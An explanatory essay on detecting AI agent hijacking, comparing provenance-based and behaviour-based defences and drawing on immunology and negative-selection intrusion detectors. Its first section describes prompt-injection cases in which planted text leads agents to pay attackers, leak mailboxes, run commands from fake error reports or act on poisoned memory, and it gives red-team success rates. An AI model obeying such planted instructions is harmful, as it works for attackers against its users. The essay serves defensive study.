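# Should AI agents detect hijacking by where an input came from or by what it is doing?

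## What agent hijacking is and the two ways to detect it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a user's behalf, such as searching the web, reading a mailbox, running code or spending money. Agent hijacking is an attack that makes the agent pursue an attacker's goal instead of its user's, usually through text that the attacker has left where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a shared file. Defenders can detect hijacking by checking where a piece of text came from or what it is making the agent do. The two checks often give the same answer, and cases are hard to judge when they don't.

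### How an agent reads and acts

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, defines an agent as software that perceives its environment, reasons about it, makes decisions and takes actions toward an objective. In practice, an agent runs in a loop. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to pay any invoices due this week. The software around the model assembles one long text, called the context, from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool (search mail, send mail, pay) and the user's request. The model reads the context and writes a continuation. If the continuation is a tool call, such as a search for "invoice", the software runs the search and adds the results to the end of the context. The model then reads the whole context again, now with a dozen emails in it, and writes the next step. The loop ends when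 the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call.

An agent becomes vulnerable when the results join its context. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, traces the problem to the way agents flatten text from every source into a single stream. The model has no built-in record of who wrote which part or how much authority the writer had, so a sentence in a retrieved email can influence it just as a sentence from the user would. A payment form avoids this problem by keeping the amount and the reference in separate boxes, so nothing a customer types in the reference box can change the amount.

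An agent that ignored all outside text could not be hijacked by it, but would lose most of its usefulness. For example, a user who asks an agent to pay emailed invoices wants the amounts, dates and account numbers in those emails to determine what it does. A defence must therefore specify which text may influence which actions.

### Hijacking and indirect prompt injection

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a list of the ten main security risks for agents, with Agent Goal Hijack first. The list drew on more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by a co-lead of the list (Sotiropoulos, 2026), describes this risk as an agent being "steered toward someone else's objectives". Attackers hide the new goal in PDFs, emails, retrieved documents or the output of other agents. In one example from the deck, an attacker sends a company an email that includes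 a request to reply with the full conversation and its earlier attachments. When an employee later asks an assistant to summarise the thread, the assistant reads the request along with everything else and sends the material out, without the employee having clicked on anything.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, uses a slightly different vocabulary. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, defines agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection: an attacker inserts malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in, and the agent then takes unintended, harmful actions. About a year later, NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* treated the two terms as synonyms. It is clearer to keep them apart. Hijacking is the result, an agent working for the wrong person.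 Indirect prompt injection is one route to it, through text planted in material the agent reads. (In a direct injection the attacker types to the model.)

Attackers are already trying this outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the security company Zscaler, describes a 2026 case in which a website posed as documentation for a Python library. The attacker had pushed the site up the search rankings so that coding agents would find it. In the page's code, the attacker included instructions to fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence, positioned off-screen so that people wouldn't see them. The attacker also put the same claim in the page's structured data, which is meant for search engines. Zscaler built a test agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, ran it in a sandbox with 26 models, and found that four of them paid. It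 is less clear whether any real agent paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the price on the page.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a second case, a campaign that the email security firm Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails carried invoices for around $88,000, posed as messages from the target company's own founders or chief executive, and mostly went to financial controllers. These are ordinary features of invoice fraud. The new element was a hidden passage for any AI agent reading the mailbox, which the attackers made white and one pixel high and encoded in characters that do not display. The same month, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another firm, Barracuda, had found phishing emails aimed at both people and AI assistants.

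### Two questions and three properties

OWASP, in the summary of its exploit roundup for April to June 2026, advised defenders to preserve the provenance of inputs and to monitor the actions agents take. These correspond to the two ways of detecting hijacking. A provenance-based defence allows or blocks an action based on where the input behind it came from. It might allow a payment requested by the user but block one requested in an incoming email. A behaviour-based defence allows or blocks an action based on the action itself or the harm that would follow. It might stop any attempt to send the whole mailbox to a stranger, whoever asked for it.

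It can be hard to tell where an input came from or what it is doing. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with origin. It describes an attack that the firm Tenet Security demonstrated on Sentry, a tool that collects error reports from running software. Anyone can submit a report to Sentry using a key that companies publish in their own web pages. Tenet submitted fake errors formatted to look exactly like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetched the fake one and ran the command inside it. Tenet put the success rate at 85% across popular agents, and the agents ran the command even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. The agent got the text from Sentry, which the developer trusts, but a stranger wrote it. A provenance-based defence therefore has to track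 who wrote the text as well as which tool delivered it.

Attackers can also fake where an input came from. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, waited for a user's click before running certain built-in tasks but never checked that the click was real. Researchers at Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could fake the click with six lines of code.

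Detecting hijacking by behaviour is also difficult, because harm is hard to observe directly. Designers of detectors often measure whether an input or action looks unusual instead, because that is easier. People frequently confuse this third property, unfamiliarity, with foreign origin and harm. Text has a foreign origin if it was written by someone other than the user or anyone else the agent is supposed to obey. Text or an action is unfamiliar if it does not resemble the detector's training data. Text is harmful if following it would hurt the user.

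An input can be foreign, unfamiliar or harmful without being all three. A new supplier's first invoice is foreign and unfamiliar but harmless. A user's first request to donate to a charity is unfamiliar but not foreign. When a thief takes over an old supplier's email account and sends the usual monthly invoice with one digit of the account number changed, the message is foreign and harmful but looks almost entirely familiar. A detector trained to notice novelty would be most likely to stop the first two and pass the third.

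### An email assistant and four inputs

In this example, an assistant can read mail, send mail and pay invoices. It also has a memory, a file of notes that it saves in one session and reads in the next. Its user has asked it to pay the month's bills, and while doing so, it encounters four inputs.

| Input | Who wrote it | Where the assistant reads it | Result of following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Notice that the assistant must log in to a portal before paying, which is true | A supplier | Incoming mail | The bill gets paid |
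| B. Instruction to forward the whole mailbox | An outsider | Incoming mail | Private mail leaks |
| C. Note of the agreed payment terms | The user | The user's notes | Bills get paid on time |
| D. False bank details for a supplier | An attacker, some weeks ago | The assistant's own memory | Money goes to the attacker |

The mailbox request (B) and the user's note (C) are the easy cases. Both kinds of defence should handle them, because the request is both foreign and harmful, while the note is neither.

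The portal notice (A) is an instruction from an outside source, but the assistant has to follow it to do what its user asked. Under a strict rule against obeying outside text, the bill would go unpaid. Relaxing the rule is also risky, because the fake documentation that Zscaler found had the same form, with an extra step required before the agent could finish the job. The supplier's notice is true and the claim about the licence fee was a lie, but an agent can't tell that from the grammar of the two messages.

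The bank details (D) are the reverse case, because an outsider wrote them but the assistant now reads them from its own memory, among notes it made itself. Xu and colleagues describe how planted entries can sit unused in this kind of memory until an agent retrieves them as trusted context. They also point out that an attacker can mislead an agent with false evidence and no instruction. Here, the entry contains an account number but no command. Sotiropoulos gives a similar case in which a poisoned memory entry corrupts an assistant's policy checks, the assistant assures a finance worker that a supplier payment has passed them, and the worker approves the fraudulent payment.

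Watching behaviour may not protect the assistant from the false details either, because paying suppliers is its job and the payment looks wrong only to someone who knows the real account number. Zscaler found the same dependence on knowing the genuine version in a second campaign, which used a fake copy of the cryptocurrency tracker DeBank. One model rated the copy as genuine when given the page alongside other web sources, and another did so when given the page alone. When the real DeBank page was included for comparison, none of the 26 models rated the copy as genuine.

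### How to measure a defence

Researchers usually start with the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. NIST measured it with AgentDojo, a test suite from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack and banking. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task for the agent with a malicious one hidden in the data. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, and the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of those succeeded 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, but the gap is a good reason to distrust any figure that comes only from old attacks. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face, are a more informative test.

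The attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In NIST's tests on five malicious tasks, the average rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. In the later competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026), by contrast, reports a more encouraging result. Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 6,000 emails arrived and the secret never leaked. The two findings are compatible, since attackers in a contest across many models and scenarios need only one success per model, and Irarrázaval tested one model guarding one secret. His assistant also had very little else to do, because he had told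 it not to reply to emails.

That matters because of the second measure, utility, which is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. An assistant that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks. Much of the loss in utility comes from false alarms, where a defence treats a harmless input or action as an attack, such as by blocking the portal notice (A).

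False alarms do more damage than their rate suggests, because most inputs are harmless. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 99% of hostile inputs while raising a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Now run 100,000 inputs through it. Of the 100 hostile ones, it flags 99. Of the 99,900 harmless ones, it flags 999. The share of alarms that are correct is

99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 0.09

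or about 9%. Ten of every eleven alarms are false. For an assistant that reads 200 items a day, this means two false alarms daily and a real attack roughly every five days. If each alarm blocks the input, the user loses ordinary work; if each alarm asks the user for permission, the user will soon get into the habit of granting it.

Catching more attacks would hardly make the alarms more reliable. A detector that caught every attack, with the same false alarm rate, would still be right in only 9.1% of its alarms. To be right in half its alarms, the original detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

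The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true rate surely varies between mailboxes. At 1 in 100, half of the same detector's alarms would be correct. In Irarrázaval's experiment, where strangers were attacking on purpose, nearly every alarm would have been correct. Ordinary users probably face far fewer attacks, so more of their alarms would be false. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first among language model risks for the third year running, although recorded incidents remain relatively few. The same arithmetic applies whether the detector looks at origin or behaviour.

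The immune system is a useful comparison because it has a similar problem. It must stop rare invaders without attacking food, harmless microbes or the body's own tissue. Since the 1990s immunologists have argued over whether it responds to foreignness, as the self/nonself view holds, or to damage, as the danger model holds. Computer scientists have built intrusion detectors on both ideas.

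## Self and nonself in immunology

On the self/nonself view, the immune system attacks what is foreign to the body and spares what belongs to it. An immune cell cannot detect where a molecule came from, so this only resembles a provenance-based defence. The cell's receptors either bind the molecule or don't, and the body's stock of receptors depends on which molecules were present while its immune cells were developing.

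### Antigens and the cells that bind them

An antigen is a molecule that an immune receptor can bind. Much of the argument about self and nonself concerns T cells, white blood cells that each carry their own version of a receptor. Helper T cells activate other immune cells, and killer T cells destroy infected cells. *Immune tolerance* (2025), the scientific background to that year's Nobel Prize in medicine, explains that developing T cells build these receptors by joining gene segments at random, which could in theory produce more than 10^15 different receptors in one person. Some will fit a virus that has never infected anyone before, but Fernholm (2025) notes in *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* that others will inevitably fit the body's own tissue.

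A T cell binds a protein fragment together with the MHC molecule that holds it on a cell's surface, rather than a whole microbe. Nearly every cell in the body displays fragments of the proteins inside it this way, so a cell infected with a virus displays bits of the virus. Antigen-presenting cells, such as macrophages and dendritic cells, also display fragments of material they swallow from their surroundings. Each fragment is a short chain of amino acids with no record of which organism made it, much as the text in an agent's context has no built-in record of who wrote it.

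### Burnet's theory

The Australian virologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet turned the self/nonself idea into a theory between 1949 and 1960. His argument in his Nobel lecture, *Immunological recognition of self* (Burnet, 1960), started from serum albumin, a blood protein. A rabbit's immune system responds to cow albumin but not to rabbit albumin, although the two presumably do the same job. Burnet argued that the rabbit's body must hold something to compare them with, much as a dictionary lets a reader check that RAXE is not an English word.

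His theory, clonal selection, supplies the dictionary in four steps:

1. Early in life, the body makes a vast number of immune cells with receptors of random shapes.
2. Cells whose receptors bind a molecule already present in the body die.
3. The surviving cells circulate. Anything they bind must, by elimination, be something that was absent during step 2.
4. A cell that binds its antigen multiplies into a clone of cells with the same receptor. The clone attacks the antigen, and its larger numbers make the next response faster.

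Burnet compared steps 1 and 2 to a computer that prints ten million random four-letter combinations while a team of English speakers strikes out every real word. The machine stores the rest and reacts whenever one of them turns up. The numbers work well. Only 26^4 = 456,976 combinations exist, so ten million draws would almost certainly produce all of them, and removing a few thousand English words would leave about 99%. (Computer scientists later built intrusion detectors on much the same procedure.)

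For T cells, steps 1 and 2 take place largely in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone. According to *Immune tolerance*, research groups in Denver and Basel showed in 1987 and 1988 that T cells which bind the body's own molecules die there, a process immunologists call negative selection. It was less clear how T cells in the thymus could encounter proteins specific to other organs, such as the pancreas or thyroid. In 2002 Mark Anderson, Christophe Benoist and Diane Mathis showed that a gene called AIRE switches on the production of these proteins inside the thymus, so new T cells are exposed to a sample of proteins from the rest of the body.

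### The tolerance experiments

The best evidence that the body acquires its self rather than inheriting it predates this work on the thymus. In 1945 Ray Owen reported that non-identical cattle twins, which share a blood supply in the womb, carry each other's red blood cells as adults. Peter Medawar's group then found, to their surprise, that such twins also accept skin grafts from each other. Burnet and Frank Fenner had by then predicted that an animal would tolerate any foreign cells established in it early enough.

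Billingham, Brent and Medawar (1953), in *Actively acquired tolerance of foreign cells*, tested the prediction on inbred strains of mice, whose members are so alike genetically that one can stand in for another. Skin from the A strain survived for about 11 days on an ordinary mouse of the CBA strain. A second A-strain graft on the same mouse lasted less than six days because the first had immunised it. The team then injected CBA fetuses in the womb with minced tissue from adult A-strain mice, and grafted A-strain skin onto them six to eight weeks after birth, according to Brent (1997) in *The Discovery of Immunologic Tolerance*. Many of the injected mice kept their grafts indefinitely.

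The tolerant mice still destroyed skin from a third strain, AU, so the injection had not weakened their immune systems in general. The team also tested whether the grafts had adapted to their hosts and lost whatever made them foreign. They gave tolerant mice lymph node tissue from CBA mice that had already rejected A-strain skin, and the transferred cells rapidly destroyed the grafts. The grafts were therefore still foreign, and the hosts had not been responding to them.

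*Medawar's legacy to cellular immunology and clinical transplantation* (Simpson, 2015) describes a fuller 1956 study by Medawar's group, whose first paper rested on a small number of mice. Injecting donor cells into newborn mice produced tolerance only in the first few days of life. Slightly later the injections had no effect, and after a few more days they made the mice reject grafts faster. The cells came from the same kind of donor each time, so a test of origin would have given the same result at every age.

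These experiments do not settle how tolerance arises. Brent points out that the group happened to choose strains in which the reactive T cells die, as Burnet's theory requires. In other strain combinations, researchers found living cells suppressing the response.

### Familiar rather than native

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Biological Notion of Self and Non-self* lists at least half a dozen definitions of "self" in use. One defines it as everything the organism's genome encodes. By that definition, the A-strain graft on a tolerant CBA mouse is nonself, and the mouse should have rejected it. The definition that fits the experiments is narrower and counts as self whatever immune cells meet under the conditions that kill or silence those cells. Self in this sense means familiarity with a training sample, which section 1 distinguished from both foreign origin and harm.

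Familiarity is normally a good guide to origin because the womb is sealed well enough that a fetus meets almost nothing except its own molecules. Cattle twins are an exception because each is exposed to the other's cells before birth, and the adult animal tolerates those cells as readily as its own. A familiarity test can stand in for a test of origin only while nobody else can add to the sample that defines what is familiar.

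The substitution also fails when a foreign molecule closely resembles a native one. Burnet's example was insulin. Cow insulin differs from human insulin in only a few amino acids, and doctors could treat diabetes with it because most patients' immune systems barely responded. When a patient did become resistant, pig insulin usually worked instead, even though pigs are as foreign to humans as cows are.

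### Four amendments

Burnet's scheme requires the body to test its immune cells against all of its own molecules and remove every cell that binds to one. The body does neither completely, and some self-binding T cells always escape the thymus. From 1970 onwards, immunologists added conditions that a cell must meet before it attacks.

The earliest came from Bretscher and Cohn (1970), in *A Theory of Self-Nonself Discrimination*, which dealt with the cells that make antibodies. An antigen usually has several sites that receptors can bind. Bretscher and Cohn proposed that a cell that binds one site shuts down unless another part of the immune system recognises a second site on the same antigen, in which case the cell starts making antibodies. This protects the body because an attack on one of its own molecules requires two mistakes at once. If, at a given moment, cells have escaped the purge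 for 1 in every 100 of the body's own sites, and the escapes are independent, the chance that cells have escaped for both of two particular sites is 1 in 10,000. A foreign molecule has no such protection, because the body never purged the cells that bind its sites.

In 1975 Kevin Lafferty and Alistair Cunningham proposed that T cells need a second signal too, and that it comes from the cell presenting the antigen. Immunologists call this costimulation. Some early support came from transplants. Discover's *The End of the Self* recounts that researchers in the 1970s managed to graft tissue between unrelated mice without drugs by first removing the donor's white blood cells. The tissue was still foreign, but it had lost the cells best able to supply the signal. In 1987 Marc Jenkins and Ronald Schwartz showed that T cells which bind their antigen without costimulation become unresponsive. By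 1990 other laboratories had identified the molecules involved as CD28 on the T cell and CD80 or CD86 on the antigen-presenting cell.

Costimulation did not explain when antigen-presenting cells supply the second signal. These cells do not go through negative selection, and some of them, such as macrophages, swallow the body's own dead cells all the time. If macrophages supplied the second signal whenever they displayed a fragment, they would constantly set off attacks on healthy tissue, so something else has to determine when they supply it.

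Charles Janeway suggested in 1989 that it was contact with microbes. Pradeu and Cooper (2012), in *The danger theory*, summarise his proposal: antigen-presenting cells have evolved to detect molecular patterns that are widespread among microbes and have changed little in evolution. One is lipopolysaccharide, which many bacteria carry in their outer membrane. Janeway accordingly replaced self and nonself with "noninfectious self" and "infectious nonself". (Polly Matzinger later argued that the trigger is damage to the body's own cells.)

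Of all the amendments, Janeway's comes closest to detection by origin. Human cells do not make lipopolysaccharide, so its presence is good evidence of bacteria, and the ability to recognize it evolved rather than being learned by each individual. But in Pradeu and Cooper's comparison of the theories, Janeway's predicts no response to foreign material that lacks a microbial pattern. A clean skin graft has no such pattern, so the theory alone cannot explain the graft rejections that the self/nonself view grew out of.

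The fourth amendment concerns cells that restrain other cells. Researchers had proposed "suppressor T cells" in the 1970s, but the field collapsed after a stretch of DNA they had linked to the cells turned out not to exist. Shimon Sakaguchi kept working on the idea. In 1995 he and his colleagues took helper T cells from healthy mice, removed those with a surface protein called CD25, and injected the rest into mice that had no thymus. The recipients developed autoimmune disease of the thyroid, stomach and other organs, unless the team returned the missing cells soon enough. The removed cells made up only 10% of helper T cells, according to The Lancet (2025).

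Sakaguchi gave the name regulatory T cells to those that hold back other T cells. In 2001 Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell traced a fatal autoimmune disease in mice, and a related one in boys called IPEX, to mutations in one gene, FOXP3. Two years later Sakaguchi's group showed that this gene controls the development of regulatory T cells, and the three shared the 2025 Nobel Prize. Their work changed the understanding of tolerance by showing that healthy animals carry T cells capable of destroying their own organs and stay healthy partly because regulatory T cells restrain them.

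### Hard cases

If the immune system attacked everything of foreign origin, pregnancy would be impossible. A fetus gets half its genes from its father and displays molecules that its mother lacks. She would reject a skin graft from the father, yet she carries the fetus to term. Simpson credits the 1956 paper with setting out this paradox. In his Nobel lecture, *Immunological Tolerance*, Medawar (1960) explained it mainly by the separation of the mother's and fetus's blood, arguing that the body must keep traffic between the two circulations under very close control. This was plausible because foreign immune cells injected into newborn mice could attack their hosts and stunt or kill them. Defenders of the self-nonself theory can now also cite regulatory T cells, which suppress immune responses, but neither explanation depends on the fetus passing as self.

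The body's own changes pose a similar problem. When a woman starts producing milk, she makes proteins that may have been absent from her tissues when her T cells were developing. AIRE partly addresses this because it lets the thymus display a tissue's proteins before the tissue begins to make them.

Food is foreign too, but the immune system usually tolerates it. Medawar described experiments in which guinea pigs that had eaten a chemical, picryl chloride, no longer developed an allergic reaction when researchers put it on their skin. The chemical was the same, so the route by which it first entered the body must have made the difference. Defenders explain this with costimulation. If food reaches T cells without the second signal, the T cells that bind it stop responding. In the early 2000s, Ralph Steinman's group found support for the general mechanism by delivering an antigen to dendritic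 cells without costimulation, which produced tolerance.

Gut bacteria are harder to explain. They are foreign, and the harmless ones carry many of the same patterns as the dangerous ones, so Janeway's receptors ought to set off a response. The usual explanation is that the gut lining keeps most bacteria away from the cells that would react, and regulatory T cells suppress responses to the rest. This is plausible, but it uses location and context to explain much of what the original theory explained by foreignness.

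Tumours present the opposite problem. They grow from the patient's own cells, so a strict test of origin would pass all of them. Burnet's comparison works better, because mutations alter proteins, and an altered protein may no longer match the sample. He speculated that immunity first evolved to remove mutated cells and only later became a defence against infection. But tumours often grow anyway, so defenders of his view have to explain why the response fails. One partial explanation is that some tumours attract large numbers of regulatory T cells. Another is that a molecule called CTLA4 restrains T cells that can already bind the tumour. James Allison found that blocking CTLA4 can release these cells to attack.

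Defenders of the self-nonself theory count autoimmune disease as support for it, even though the disease looks like a failure of the theory. Medawar reasoned that the body should attack only those of its own parts that immune cells had no chance to meet early on. That was too strict, but later evidence has supported the link between faulty tolerance and disease. People with a defective AIRE gene, whose thymus displays an incomplete sample of the body's own proteins, develop a rare disease in which the immune system attacks several glands. In people with a defective FOXP3 gene, regulatory T cells fail to restrain such attacks.

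The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some immune reaction to the body's own components is normal in healthy people, which Burnet's original scheme did not allow. Bretscher (2014), in *The Activation and Inactivation of Mature CD4 T cells*, defends a revised version in which early selection deals with most of the body's antigens and a later safeguard covers the rest. Under this safeguard, a mature T cell that meets its antigen alone shuts down, and only cooperating cells become active. On this account, a healthy body can contain many self-reactive cells as long as they rarely get the cooperation they need to become active.

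The last hard case is molecular mimicry, in which part of a microbe resembles part of its host, a resemblance Fernholm describes as a form of camouflage. Burnet's computer could be fooled in the same way. *Gift* is the German word for poison, but the English speakers would strike out GIFT because it is an ordinary English word, and the machine would then ignore it whoever typed it and whatever they meant. The fake error reports that reached coding agents through Sentry had a similar advantage, because they copied the format of genuine advice.

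Mimicry can also lead the immune system to harm the body. If a T cell that binds both a microbe and the body's own tissue survives selection, an infection can activate it, and it may then attack the tissue. The textbook example is rheumatic fever, in which an immune response to a throat infection damages the heart, though this response involves antibodies as well as T cells.

Defenders accept that both kinds of error occur, since any test that compares shapes will fail when the shapes match, but they reply that full camouflage is difficult. A microbe contains many proteins, each of which yields many fragments, and a single unfamiliar fragment may be enough for some T cell to bind. MHC molecules also vary from person to person and hold different fragments, so a microbe that escapes detection in one person may be detected in another.

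## Negative selection for detecting network intrusions

In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues published a program that works in nearly the same way as Burnet's imaginary word-printing computer, with computer files in place of the dictionary. They modelled it on negative selection in the thymus, and the algorithm is now called negative selection too. Somayaji's *Learning from the Immune System* calls it the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

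Negative selection appealed to researchers because it might catch new attacks. Most virus scanners of the time searched for patterns copied from known viruses, so a new virus could go undetected until someone had studied it. Forrest and colleagues wanted a program that would learn what belonged on a computer and flag anything else. Researchers later applied the same idea to intrusion detection, which means watching a computer or network for signs of a break-in.

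### The algorithm

The program protects a body of data, such as a program file, which it assumes to be clean at the start.

1. It cuts the data into strings of equal length. These strings are self.
2. It generates a random string of the same length, as a candidate detector.
3. It compares the candidate with every self string, and discards the candidate if it matches any of them.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has enough detectors.
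5. From then on, it keeps comparing the detectors with the data. A match means that something has changed, because no detector matched the original strings.

Under the r-contiguous rule, two strings match if they agree in at least r adjacent positions. If the program required complete agreement, each detector would match only one string. In an example from the paper, r is 2 and the self strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The candidate 1000 agrees with 0000 in the last three positions, so the program discards it. The candidate 1101 doesn't agree with any self string in two adjacent positions, so it becomes a detector. If a virus changes 0000 to 0101, the detector agrees with the new string in the last three positions and the program raises an alarm.

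Each computer generates its own random detectors, so the next machine may still detect an intruder that gets past the first. But the method doesn't detect deletions, and it suits only data that changes little over time.

### The cost of finding detectors

The cost depends on the chance P that two random strings match. Take strings of length l, written in an alphabet of m symbols. A run of r agreements can begin at the first position, with a chance of m^−r. It can also begin at any of the l − r later positions, but then a disagreement has to come just before it, which has a chance of (m − 1)/m. Adding these up gives the formula that Forrest and colleagues use:

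P ≈ m^−r × [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1]

For binary strings of length 32 with r = 8, this is 13/256, or about 0.051.

Suppose the defender accepts a 10% chance of missing an intruder that is a single random string. One detector misses it with probability 1 − P, so N detectors all miss it with probability (1 − P)^N, which is roughly e^(−PN). Setting this to 0.1 gives N = ln(10)/P, or about 46 detectors. This number does not depend on the amount of protected data, so 46 detectors would seem to be enough for a file of any size.

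The catch is in step 3. With S self strings, a candidate survives with a chance of only (1 − P)^S, so the number of candidates the program has to try is

ln(10) / [P × (1 − P)^S]

That comes to about 8,300 candidates for 100 self strings and about 1.5 million for 200. (The exact match probability is slightly lower, at 0.0502, which gives about 7,900 and 1.4 million.) The number of candidates doubles with roughly every 13 extra self strings. When Forrest and colleagues ran the procedure on 128 random self strings, they needed 34,915 candidates on average, close to the 33,561 they had calculated. Those 128 strings total 512 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text.

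A stricter matching rule rejects fewer candidates, so with r = 11 and 200 self strings, about 1,260 candidates are enough. But each detector covers less, so the program needs about 410 detectors instead of 46. The search needs the fewest candidates when P is about 1/S, and the number of detectors then grows in proportion to the data.

Real files were much easier to protect than random strings. Forrest and colleagues split a small DOS program into 655 self strings and infected it with a virus called Timid. With r = 9, ten detectors caught the change in all 100 trials, and finding those ten took about 7,300 candidates. By the formula, random self strings would have required about 100 million. Program code is repetitive, so it rules out fewer candidates than random data would. The virus also altered around 76 strings, and matching any one of them was enough to detect it.

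### LISYS

In the late 1990s, researchers applied the same approach to networks instead of files. In *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, Hofmeyr and Forrest describe LISYS, a program that monitors new connections between computers. It records each connection as the addresses of the two computers and the service they use, such as email or remote login, and compresses this into 49 bits. Self is the set of connections that occur often. Unlike a file, this set is never complete, because people keep making connections they haven't made before.

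LISYS therefore gives its detectors a life cycle. A new random detector spends four days in training, and the program discards it if it matches any connection in that time. A detector that survives training stays in service for about two weeks on average. It alerts a human operator only after ten matches within a fairly short period. If the operator confirms within a day that the connection is hostile, the detector becomes a long-lived memory detector, which needs only one match to raise an alarm. Otherwise the program replaces it with a new one.

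Hofmeyr and Forrest present the operator's confirmation as a crude form of costimulation, the T cell's second signal. The operator doesn't have to answer false alarms, because the system treats silence as a no. But if the operator is away for a day, the system will also delete the detectors that caught a real attack.

The test data came from 50 computers at the University of New Mexico over 50 days. The researchers also had records of seven real incidents on the network. Most were probes for weak services, but at least one intruder got into a computer. In a simulation with 100 detectors per computer, LISYS detected all seven incidents and raised an average of 1.76 false alarms a day. At 25,000 connections a day, that is about one per 14,000 connections, far below the 1% rate that made most alarms false in the earlier example of hostile and harmless inputs.

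LISYS used more than string matching to keep false alarms down. Requiring ten matches instead of one cut them nearly tenfold, and the operator's feedback cut them by a factor of three. With half a day of training instead of four days, false alarms rose to 15 a day.

The test was easier than monitoring a live network in two ways. Hofmeyr and Forrest removed the traffic of web and file servers, which constantly accept connections from new computers, and this reduced the record from 2.3 million connections to 1.5 million. They also simulated normal traffic by drawing at random from the recorded connections, of which 3,900 were distinct, so the simulation never included a harmless connection that was not already in the record.

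### Later tests of LISYS

Two later studies, both from Forrest's group, used new data. In *Revisiting LISYS*, Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman tested a simplified version, without the operator, on a network of six computers. They recorded two weeks of ordinary use and then attacked the network with a free security scanner. In one group of five attacks, LISYS clearly detected two (a flood of connections and an attack on a file server). It also reacted strongly to a full scan of the network's services. In another group, which began with a stealthier scan, it detected nothing unusual during the first half.

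Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003), in *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System*, ran the full system, LISYS, on 62 days of traffic from 17 machines, keeping events in their real order. They compared it with about the simplest detector possible, which lists the 860 distinct connection openings seen in the first 30 days and flags any others. The simple detector flagged 97.7% of attack packets but raised 101.7 false alarms a day, while LISYS flagged 61.4% and raised 4.1 false alarms a day.

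An attack usually consists of many packets, and flagging one may be enough to alert somebody. By that standard, LISYS detected four of the five attacks in most of its 120 runs. It detected the fifth, an attack on the firewall, in only one run. That attack consisted of 12 packets, and the researchers had raised the number of matches needed for an alarm from 10 to 100. They chose this setting using part of the test data, including attacks, so the results may somewhat overstate LISYS's performance.

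Glickman and colleagues then added operator feedback and approximate matching from LISYS to the simple list. With these additions, the list flagged between 80% and 98% of attack packets at around 20 false alarms a day, and a site that could tolerate that many might well prefer it. LISYS still did better at fewer than ten false alarms a day. Much of LISYS's success therefore came from features that also work without negative selection.

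### Longer records and larger networks

A connection's two addresses and service reveal little about what passes between the computers. Balthrop and colleagues cite an informal survey suggesting that a perfect detector that saw only how connections open would catch at most about 40% of the common kinds of attack. Catching the rest requires more information about each connection, and therefore longer strings.

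Kim and Bentley tried this in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*. They described each connection by 33 properties, such as its duration and number of packets, and coded each property as a digit from 0 to 9. They used a small self set of 192 outgoing email connections, 154 for training and 38 for testing. With r = 4, their program found no valid detectors in a day, although the formula predicted that about 955 candidates would yield 535. The formula assumes that self strings are random, so it was wrong again, this time by being far too optimistic.

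With r = 9, valid detectors were easy to find, at about 70 seconds each, but each one covered very little. After 20 hours the program had 1,000 detectors. They flagged between 14% and 16% of the connections in four sets of attack traffic and 12.6% of the harmless email connections, so an alarm was almost no help in telling whether a connection was hostile. Kim and Bentley estimated that detecting 80% of intrusions would require 643,775,165 detectors, which would take 1,429 years to generate. The formula they printed gives about 71 million detectors and 158 years, which is still impractical.

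They concluded that negative selection should only remove bad detectors and that some other process should produce good ones. That role is closer to what negative selection does in the body.

Balthrop and colleagues replied that Kim and Bentley's conclusion was too strong. A detector with r = 4 matches roughly 100,000 times as many strings as one with r = 9, and Kim and Bentley tested no values in between. Their traffic data also covered less than 20 minutes, too short a period to establish what is normal on a network. These objections to the experiment are fair, but they don't show that any value of r would have worked with the longer records, and LISYS was practical largely because it examined so little data.

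*On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection* (Stibor, 2006) gives a much larger estimate. A hypothetical network of 254 computers, each using 500 services on each of 254 servers, would have about 32 million self strings. With LISYS's settings, finding one valid detector would then take about 10^66,781 candidates.

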